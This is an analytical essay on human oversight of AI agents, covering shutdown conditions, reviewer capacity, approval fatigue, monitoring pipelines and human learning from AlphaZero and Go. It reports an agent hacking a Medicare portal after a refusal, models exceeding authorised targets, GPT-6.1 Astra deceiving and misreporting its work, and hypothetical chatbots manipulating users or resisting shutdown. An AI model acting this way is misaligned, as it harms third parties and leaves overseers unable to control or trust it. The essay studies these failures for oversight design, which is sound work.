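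Plaut's group has also shown that asking can work in theory. A learner that has to try an action to find out what it does may make a mistake it can never undo. The group proved that an agent that can ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations will do nearly as well as the mentor over time, while asking less and less often. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of decisions, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 times in its first million (0.1%).

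The proof assumes that the agent can tell exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. It also measures success against the mentor. If the mentor is a board with no settled view about grief, an agent that does as well as the mentor has only learned to copy the answer the board happened to give. That answer would then govern later cases that seem similar, though no one decided that it should.

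Plaut would have the agent decline to act when no mentor is available. He and Sarah Liaw proved that this can also work, in a model where declining always earns zero and acting could turn out arbitrarily badly. The dementia drug does not fit this model, because patients who go without it may lose their memories.

### Conditions for human control

An agent that asks also has to let the answer change what it does. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which a person who can tell an AI to shut down is really in control of it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It might manipulate the user into staying, or open a new window when told to stop. They require three things:

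- The agent is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when the person asks.
- The agent ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
- The agent is cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than some neutral baseline.

Together these conditions guarantee that the person does at least as well as the baseline. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person says stop and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures is no worse than the baseline.

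Caution matters because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. Suppose the hospital's drug system is equally likely to leave the network 30 better off or 50 worse off than if it had never been installed, and the board can tell which. If the board can switch it off without loss, the average result is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. But if the network has lost its human buyers and switching off would mean a loss of 60, the board keeps even the bad system running, and the average falls to 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10, although the system obeys every order.

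An agent could also try to guess when the person would want it to stop, and stop without being told. Carey and Everitt show that this can work, but if the agent is uncertain about the person's values and doesn't simply shut down every time, it can succeed only by letting the person give an informed instruction and then following it. This supports the optimists, because it gives an uncertain agent a reason to ask.

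Guessing can also fail when wishes change. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, so that it still shuts down whenever the user's values favour shutdown. If the user came to want simply to be obeyed, this chatbot would fail them. An obedient agent that keeps the user vigilant would still serve them, as long as they remained vigilant after the change. The optimists expect people's wishes to grow as they work with AI, so they need an obedient agent like this.

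Carey and Everitt admit that vigilance and caution are hard to build, because both definitions refer to the person's true values, and anyone who could write those values into a system would hardly need instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, training agents to explain its consequences, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. But in the case of the grief-dulling drug, the board may not have formed its values yet, and obedience is the only one of the three conditions with a clear meaning without them. An agent can also meet all three conditions and still influence what a person wants, if it does enough good in other ways. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a drug system that made the hospitals much safer could steer the board's view of grief without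 breaking the conditions.

### The question nobody sees

Some choices matter morally even though neither the AI nor the person has noticed. Suppose the hospital system tests drugs on detailed simulations of patients and makes them more and more realistic. If such simulations could suffer, running millions of them would be seriously wrong. Nobody on the wards has ever objected to a simulation, so the system estimates p as almost zero and proceeds. The situation may even look familiar, since each simulation differs only slightly from the previous one.

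In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano accepted that an AI might destroy a great deal of value by deciding a morally important question wrongly, without realising that it was worth asking about. He did not count this as a failure of corrigibility or alignment, because the AI would still be trying to do what its user wants and would have made a moral error, as people do. An AI that secretly planned to kill everyone would be misaligned, because it would know that its user objected. Dai found this use of words unintuitive, because he thought an AI that commits a moral atrocity after misunderstanding its user is trying to do something the user does not want.

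Christiano thought that nobody will build an AI that knows every morally relevant fact, so any realistic standard has to weigh the value of asking a person against the burden of asking. That seems right, but it means that a perfectly corrigible AI could still fail to ask about the choices people would most want to make themselves. Dai also worried that an AI that understood its user less well than a typical human assistant does would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how safe an assistant is, and that an AI of roughly human ability might not be worse at it.

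Random checks offer some protection, since they don't depend on the AI's estimate of p. Suppose the system shows the board one decision in every 1,000, chosen at random, with an explanation. If it makes some kind of decision 5,000 times, the board will see at least one example with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The board would probably see one of the simulations and could ask what it was, but it would still have to realise that something was wrong. Random checks are also unlikely to catch choices that arise only once, such as whether to offer the grief-dulling drug at all.

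### Do agents stop and ask?

Many of the questions that agents face at work are easier than these, and researchers have started to measure whether agents stop when such questions come up. In 2025, Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. In one version, the instructions required the model to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences, or if it needed more information about the situation or what it should be doing. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

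These instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 compared with the standard ones and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gained more than open models did. The result suggests that many models could already recognise risky moments but did not act on them until told to. Plaut acknowledged that a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well. Quitting the task, as the models did in this test, is also easier than asking a useful question and using the answer.

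In the best-known failure of 2026, the agent did not need subtle judgement to know that it should ask a person. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes how the agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after being denied some information. OpenAI told reporters that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

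The refusal clearly showed that somebody objected, and OpenAI later said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Like the pharmacists with look-alike tablets, its staff had a settled wish that nobody had needed to write down. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would therefore probably have helped little. The agent needed to treat a refusal as a reason to stop. The case also shows that p has to include objections from people other than the principal, such as the portal's owners.

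One incident can't show how often agents do this. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The behaviour may be very rare, or reviewers may have missed other cases. The documents also show that OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. By then it was up to the company to decide whether to escalate, and no law required it to. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome such a law. In November, the government promised to require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to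 set up a regulator.

Developers also run their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

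That apparent rapid progress did not carry over to other tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. An agent may have learned to respect one kind of limit without learning to respect limits in general, which is the same difficulty Plaut describes.

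The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for escalation, because a person who relies on them would not learn that the agent had skipped a question. However, OpenAI found these problems before release and acted on them.

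Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. In the ask-or-act rule, training a model to finish tasks can have the same effect as raising c. If training makes an agent act as though a question costs $200 instead of $20, it will ask about a $5,000 risk only when the chance of an objection is above 4%, so it will go ahead in the 2% case, where it should have stopped to ask.

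OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction works even if an agent doesn't know when to ask, but it suits training better than a hospital, where a system has to be able to place orders. The company also sells the same model to people with very different stakes. A programmer who can undo a change in seconds will want few questions, while a hospital board would want many more. The model therefore has to work out from the setting how much harm a mistake could do, and it will be least reliable at this in unfamiliar settings.

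## How many questions can people answer, and how fast?

An agent that stops to ask at the right moments still needs somebody to answer. The ask-or-act rule used a fixed penalty for asking, but the penalty rises when the person already has other questions to answer, because the agent has to wait.

### One reviewer and many agents

Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to answer a question, and each agent asks one every two hours on average. The reviewer can answer 12 questions an hour and N agents ask N/2 an hour, so 24 agents ask questions as fast as the reviewer can answer them. If the questions came at even intervals, 23 agents would cause hardly any delay.

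Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, usually starts from random arrivals. A question is equally likely to arrive at any moment, whenever the last one came, and answering times also vary at random around their average. Let λ be the number of questions that arrive per hour and μ the number the reviewer can answer. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. Let pₙ be the share of time during which n questions are open, including the one the reviewer is working on. Over a long period, the number of open questions must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so

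λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁.

Each p is therefore ρ times the one before it. Since they add up to 1, pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number of open questions is ρ/(1 − ρ). By a result called Little's law, this average equals the arrival rate times W, the average time a question stays open. So

W = ρ/(λ(1 − ρ)) = 1/(μ − λ).

In the example, W is 1/(12 − N/2) hours, which includes the time the reviewer spends answering.

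| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 23 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 agents to 23 makes the wait four times as long. The reviewer needs spare time to clear the backlog when several questions arrive together, so an employer who sees an idle reviewer and adds agents may cause long delays.

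The model assumes that agents carry on working, and asking, while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot grow without limit, but the agents sit idle instead. Robotics researchers study this case with a formula called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed to estimate how many robots one operator can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

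Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. For AI agents with a neglect time of 120 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, the fan-out, or the number of agents one reviewer can handle, is 25. It is 25 rather than 24 because an agent's two hours of work start only after the reviewer has finished with it.

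Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots need attention at once. If 25 agents stop at random times, each waits an average of about 23 minutes for an answer, even though the reviewer is idle 12% of the time. With 50 agents, the reviewer is almost always busy and needs 250 minutes to answer them all, so each agent works for 120 minutes and then waits for 130.

Something like this already happens at AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In the example, each reviewer would need to supervise 120 agents to produce that figure. Anthropic's staff probably supervise far fewer, and some of the waiting may come from sessions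 people left open while in meetings or at home.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how well the company oversees its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent asked one question every two hours, and each question took five minutes to answer, the 15,000 questions an hour would keep at least 1,250 reviewers busy. Covering three shifts a day would take 3,750 people, more than the little over 3,500 that Anthropic employs, according to Inc. Russia.

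### Attention fails first

The model also assumes that the reviewer spends five minutes on each question, however long the queue gets. Real reviewers can speed up. At one minute per question, one person can keep up with almost 120 agents and the company's records will show no backlog, so a short queue is poor evidence that reviewers are reading the questions.

Timothy B. Lee grew tired of approving the commands of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, one at a time. He wrote in Understanding AI that he often didn't understand what it was trying to do or why. He gave it blanket permission to run many common commands, which shows how easily a person can stop answering questions while remaining officially in charge.

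Many users behave as Lee did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

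That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

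The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic was also justifying replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Even so, a reviewer would have to be several times more careful than these testers to catch half of the dangerous requests.

Two explanations fit this result. The testers may have stopped reading, which is often called approval fatigue, or they may have read the command and assumed the system had a good reason to propose it. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias, meaning that people follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A management professor at Drexel University, cited by Inc. Russia, thinks good performance encourages this bias. When an AI system works reliably for months,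 employees learn that checking rarely changes the result, but their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Taking over also requires recent practice and an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing, and a person who only monitors it loses both. She noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

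Specialists now call that picture situational awareness. A reviewer who moves between 20 agents has to rebuild it for each question. If this takes another five minutes, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls from 25 to 13. Reviewers can save those minutes by approving the request without finding out what the agent has been doing, and the queue won't show that they skipped this step.

### Code review under load

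Software companies offer the best evidence of what happens to human checking when AI produces more work, because they record who reviewed each change. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the changes join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

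The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company also grew, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

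The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received a silent approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, but silently approved about twice as many pull requests afterward. It looks as though reviewers at the company could do only a nearly fixed amount of careful reading, and spent very little of it on the extra work.

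Lee had predicted the opposite. He thought programmers could spend more time on review as agents took over routine coding, making releases more rigorous. That may still happen at companies that choose it, but this company used the time to produce more code.

He and colleagues did not find that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary. However, they warn that these measures miss later defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and had set a public target for output but none for review.

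*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those written with AI. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat its work. The review rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout the period. Their rate was already only about 50% before such agents existed, so agents explain at most part of why it is low.

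Other figures look worse but are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers saved their attention for the riskiest changes.

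### Asking people less often

Optimists can reply that people shouldn't try to answer every question and could, for example, approve policies instead of individual cases. Suppose a policy takes the reviewer 30 minutes to settle but covers ten questions that would otherwise take five minutes each. The average falls to three minutes a question, and the reviewer can keep up with almost 40 agents instead of 24. The gain disappears if the policy covers only six questions.

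People also seem to pay more attention to broader choices. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan to add details they forgot to mention, but that still shows they read it. They already divide the work roughly along these lines. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of Anthropic customer stories, one engineer runs three or four sessions at once without approving each step, but checks the work himself when it affects other teams.

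A policy works when later cases resemble those that people had in mind when they approved it. The hospital board could approve a policy on the emergency reserve of antibiotics, and the chief pharmacist would then rarely need to decide when to use it. But a policy for "drugs that reduce dementia" might cover the grief-dulling drug only because nobody had thought of such a drug when the board approved it, and the board would save time by skipping the question it most needed to discuss.

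A reviewer can instead read a random sample of decisions. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's 3,000 test cases, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 random decisions can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Reading 300 decisions at five minutes each takes 25 hours, however many agents there are. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad decision. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, could rule out only rates above about 7%. Sampling also finds errors only after the agent has acted, and a 1% error rate across ten million decisions would still mean 100,000 errors. It therefore suits decisions that people can undo or that do little harm individually.

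AI can also sort the questions by urgency. Suppose 23 agents share one reviewer, a tenth of their questions are urgent, and the reviewer always drops other work to answer those. Urgent questions then take 1/(12 − 1.15) hours, or about 5.5 minutes, instead of two hours, while the others take about 13 minutes longer. With 30 agents, urgent questions would still get quick answers, but three of the others every hour would never get one, which is acceptable only if the AI sorts the questions correctly.

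Anthropic's own monitoring works this way. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. That is roughly one human review for every four or five million decisions.

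This is much better than asking people to approve a billion requests, which would take 1.4 million hours even at five seconds each. It also gives people time to read the 50 cases properly. But the sorter, like any agent, has difficulty judging which questions matter. It could rank the ever more realistic simulations of patients near the bottom, where people would see them only in a random check.

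Summaries raise capacity differently, by shortening the time per question. A reviewer who needs one minute instead of five can handle five times as many agents. But the reviewer is then judging the summary, and GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work show why a separate system should write it. Even an accurate summary leaves things out, and whoever writes it decides what the reviewer gets to consider. Reviewers also might not understand the full version, which is a separate problem.

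Employers can at least measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment could become a routine check, with the hospital's software occasionally slipping an obviously bad proposal in among the real ones and counting how often staff approve it. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. These checks would make some reviewers more careful and show the network when it was giving them too many questions.

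### Decisions that can wait

Lee's strongest argument about speed is that physical work takes time. In Understanding AI, he suggested that AI agents might one day draw up a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, but the company would still need months or years to build the factory. If construction takes 18 months, a week of review adds a little over 1% to the total, and the review may improve the factory for years afterwards. Lee added that the people who sign off on such decisions tend not to hurry, because they face serious consequences for a mistake and nobody fires them for holding too many meetings.

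Physical limits also keep down the number of questions people must answer. An agent can draw any number of blueprints, but a company has the money and builders for only a few factories, and needs to review only the ones it might build. Software has no such limit, which may be why review came under so much pressure at the company that He and colleagues studied. Most of the hospital network's large decisions are more like building factories. Suppliers need months to produce a new drug and a trial takes years, so the board can spend several weeks considering the dementia drug and add only a small fraction to the wait for treatment, though some patients will fall ill in those weeks.

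How long an action takes to carry out is only a rough guide to whether it can wait for a person's answer. An order for antibiotics may take a week to arrive, but a ward that runs out tomorrow can't wait for the next board meeting to approve it. A better test is to compare what is lost with each hour of delay against the value of the answer. By that test, decisions about factories, drug lists, court filings and laws can usually wait, but those in trading, cyber defence and combat often can't, because the opportunity disappears or the damage spreads before anyone has read the question.

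US markets provided an example on 6 May 2010. Share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In their report on what people now call the flash crash, staff of the two US market regulators concluded that a large sale of futures contracts, which are agreements tied here to the level of a share index, had set it off. The seller used a program to dispose of 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It told the program to match 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, passed the contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program went faster. In one period of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. (US prosecutors later accused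 another trader of contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.)

No person could have reviewed those trades as they happened. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares went on trading at absurd prices, from a cent to $100,000, for several minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

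People can therefore keep some control over decisions they are too slow to make by deciding beforehand when machines must stop. The hospital network could halt all automatic orders if they exceeded ten times the usual daily amount. This works when something measurable gives early warning and stopping does little harm. A market can do without trading for five seconds, but a halt is more dangerous in cyber defence, where disconnecting a computer may stop an intruder or shut down equipment patients need. The network could let its system isolate office computers immediately but require a person's approval before it cut off intensive care monitors. Staff would have to settle this before an attack, when they had time to think.

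In combat, an enemy has no reason to wait while a person decides. One of Lee's readers objected in the comments on Understanding AI that the factory is a misleading example, because nobody would want a bodyguard to wait for approval, especially if the attacker used AI that did not wait. Lee agreed that combat was one of the harder cases, and expected armed forces to hand some decisions to machines with bad results. But he distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. He thought an army may let a drone decide when to fire at its assigned target, but that commanders will still decide how many drones to send and what kinds of target to attack.

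This distinction helps, since strategic decisions are fewer and usually allow more time. But in the flash crash, people made the strategic decision to sell 75,000 contracts and left only the pace of the sales to the program, and this apparently tactical detail helped cause a crash that nobody wanted. Similarly, commanders could choose every mission while thousands of quick decisions by drones on both sides escalated the war.

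Other questions are slow because people have not yet settled what they want. Suppose that one question in 200 has no ready answer and takes the reviewer five hours of discussion instead of five minutes. The average time per question rises to about 6.5 minutes, and the reviewer can keep up with only 18 agents. With 20 agents, the wait was previously half an hour, but now the queue would keep growing. The network could send such questions to a separate committee so that they no longer held up the others. But a committee of any size would need more than five hours to settle the question of the grief-dulling drug.

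## Do people form new concepts and preferences by working with stronger systems?

A committee that spends weeks on the grief-dulling drug will get further than one that spends an afternoon only if the extra time gives its members new ideas or wishes. The optimists' fourth premise is that people who work with stronger systems keep developing new concepts and wishes.

In Timothy B. Lee's example from Understanding AI, a chief executive sees a factory blueprint and remembers a goal she forgot to mention. She already had that goal, and the optimists need something stronger. Suppose the blueprint puts the offices on a gallery above the production line, and she finds she wants managers to see the machines all day, which had never occurred to her. She formed that new preference because she saw the proposal, but she already knew what offices and production lines were. The hospital board doesn't even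 have words for what a patient with muted grief is missing, so it would also have to learn new concepts, possibly from the system itself.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The most direct evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not, and tried to teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and their test was that a player who learns the concept should be able to solve new problems with it.

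AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers and looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for a set of weights, most of them zero, that made the weighted sum of these numbers higher at every step of the continuation AlphaZero preferred than in the ones it rejected. Each set of weights they found was a candidate concept.

The researchers discarded more than 98% of the candidate concepts, many of which were familiar or applied to only one position. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. After studying examples of the concept, the weaker version had to choose the final version's moves more often in positions it had not seen. The concept also had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. When the researchers instead trained the weaker version on random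 positions from AlphaZero's games, it improved much less.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

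| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour matters because Black's pawn move weakens the defence around the king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and has the better position. If Black's pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

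The gains are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed level on three, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.12, but that spread of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. They acknowledged that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although they thought such experienced players would need little prompting. They could have tested this by teaching some of the grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions, as they had done with the weaker program. They called the study a proof of concept.

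Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words, describing one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". So the players may have learned to recognise something that neither they nor their teachers could explain. That is useful in chess, but it would be a problem for a hospital board that has to justify its decision to patients.

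### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. By the end of 2017, anyone could study with free programs stronger than any person. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used one of the free programs, KataGo, to score each move as

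100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97.

The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game, the gain was about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance for a typical move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved. But TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argued in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show a minimal effect.

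Players also became better at playing novel moves. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records. Before AI, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower and came earlier in the game.

The professionals seem to have learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, which is what the chess researchers meant by a concept. Memorising the programs' moves seems unlikely to explain all of their improvement. About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games have diverged from all earlier ones. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved as well. Shin and colleagues left open whether the novelty caused the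 improvement.

A later study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), found similar evidence. It measured how strongly different parts of a board depend on one another, and found that professionals now sustain positions that are more interdependent than those of earlier generations and nearly as interdependent as those of the best programs. A high score does not always indicate skill, since beginners also score highly because of messy local fights.

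Go programs are still far ahead of people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with two extra stones. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. He thought he would have a chance against the AlphaGo of 2016. If he is right, ten years of study brought the best human player about level with a program that others surpassed long ago.

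The optimists' argument doesn't require people to catch up with stronger systems, because people can want things they couldn't produce themselves. Lee's chief executive, for example, could not have drawn the blueprint. How much people must understand before they can judge a proposal is a separate problem, but it gets harder if the gap between people and these systems keeps growing.

### Experts and everyone else

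In Dong-Ilbo's *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름”* (2026), a South Korean newspaper interview, the Go player Shin Jin-seo recalled that he at first saw no reason to copy AI moves he did not understand. He changed his mind after losing several times to players who had studied with AI. From 2018, he spent about 90% of his study time on AI for two to three years, comparing the move he wanted to play with the program's choice and trying to work out why they differed.

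Few people use AI like this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may come from who they were.

Programmers show a similar divide between experts and others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed a stronger practice-style "signature" improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite student competitions. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that some people use AI to support their practice while others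 use it to replace practice, and that competitions that ban AI select the first group. This is a correlation, and other differences between elite and ordinary users could also explain it.

Experts can lose skills as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

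The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall may be small. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained conventionally. The two results are compatible, because a system that points out growths could teach beginners where to look while letting experts look less carefully.

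In controlled experiments on learning, AI repeatedly improves people's performance while they use it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The results depend heavily on how the AI helps. The review also warns that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because companies record how people use AI but not what they learn.

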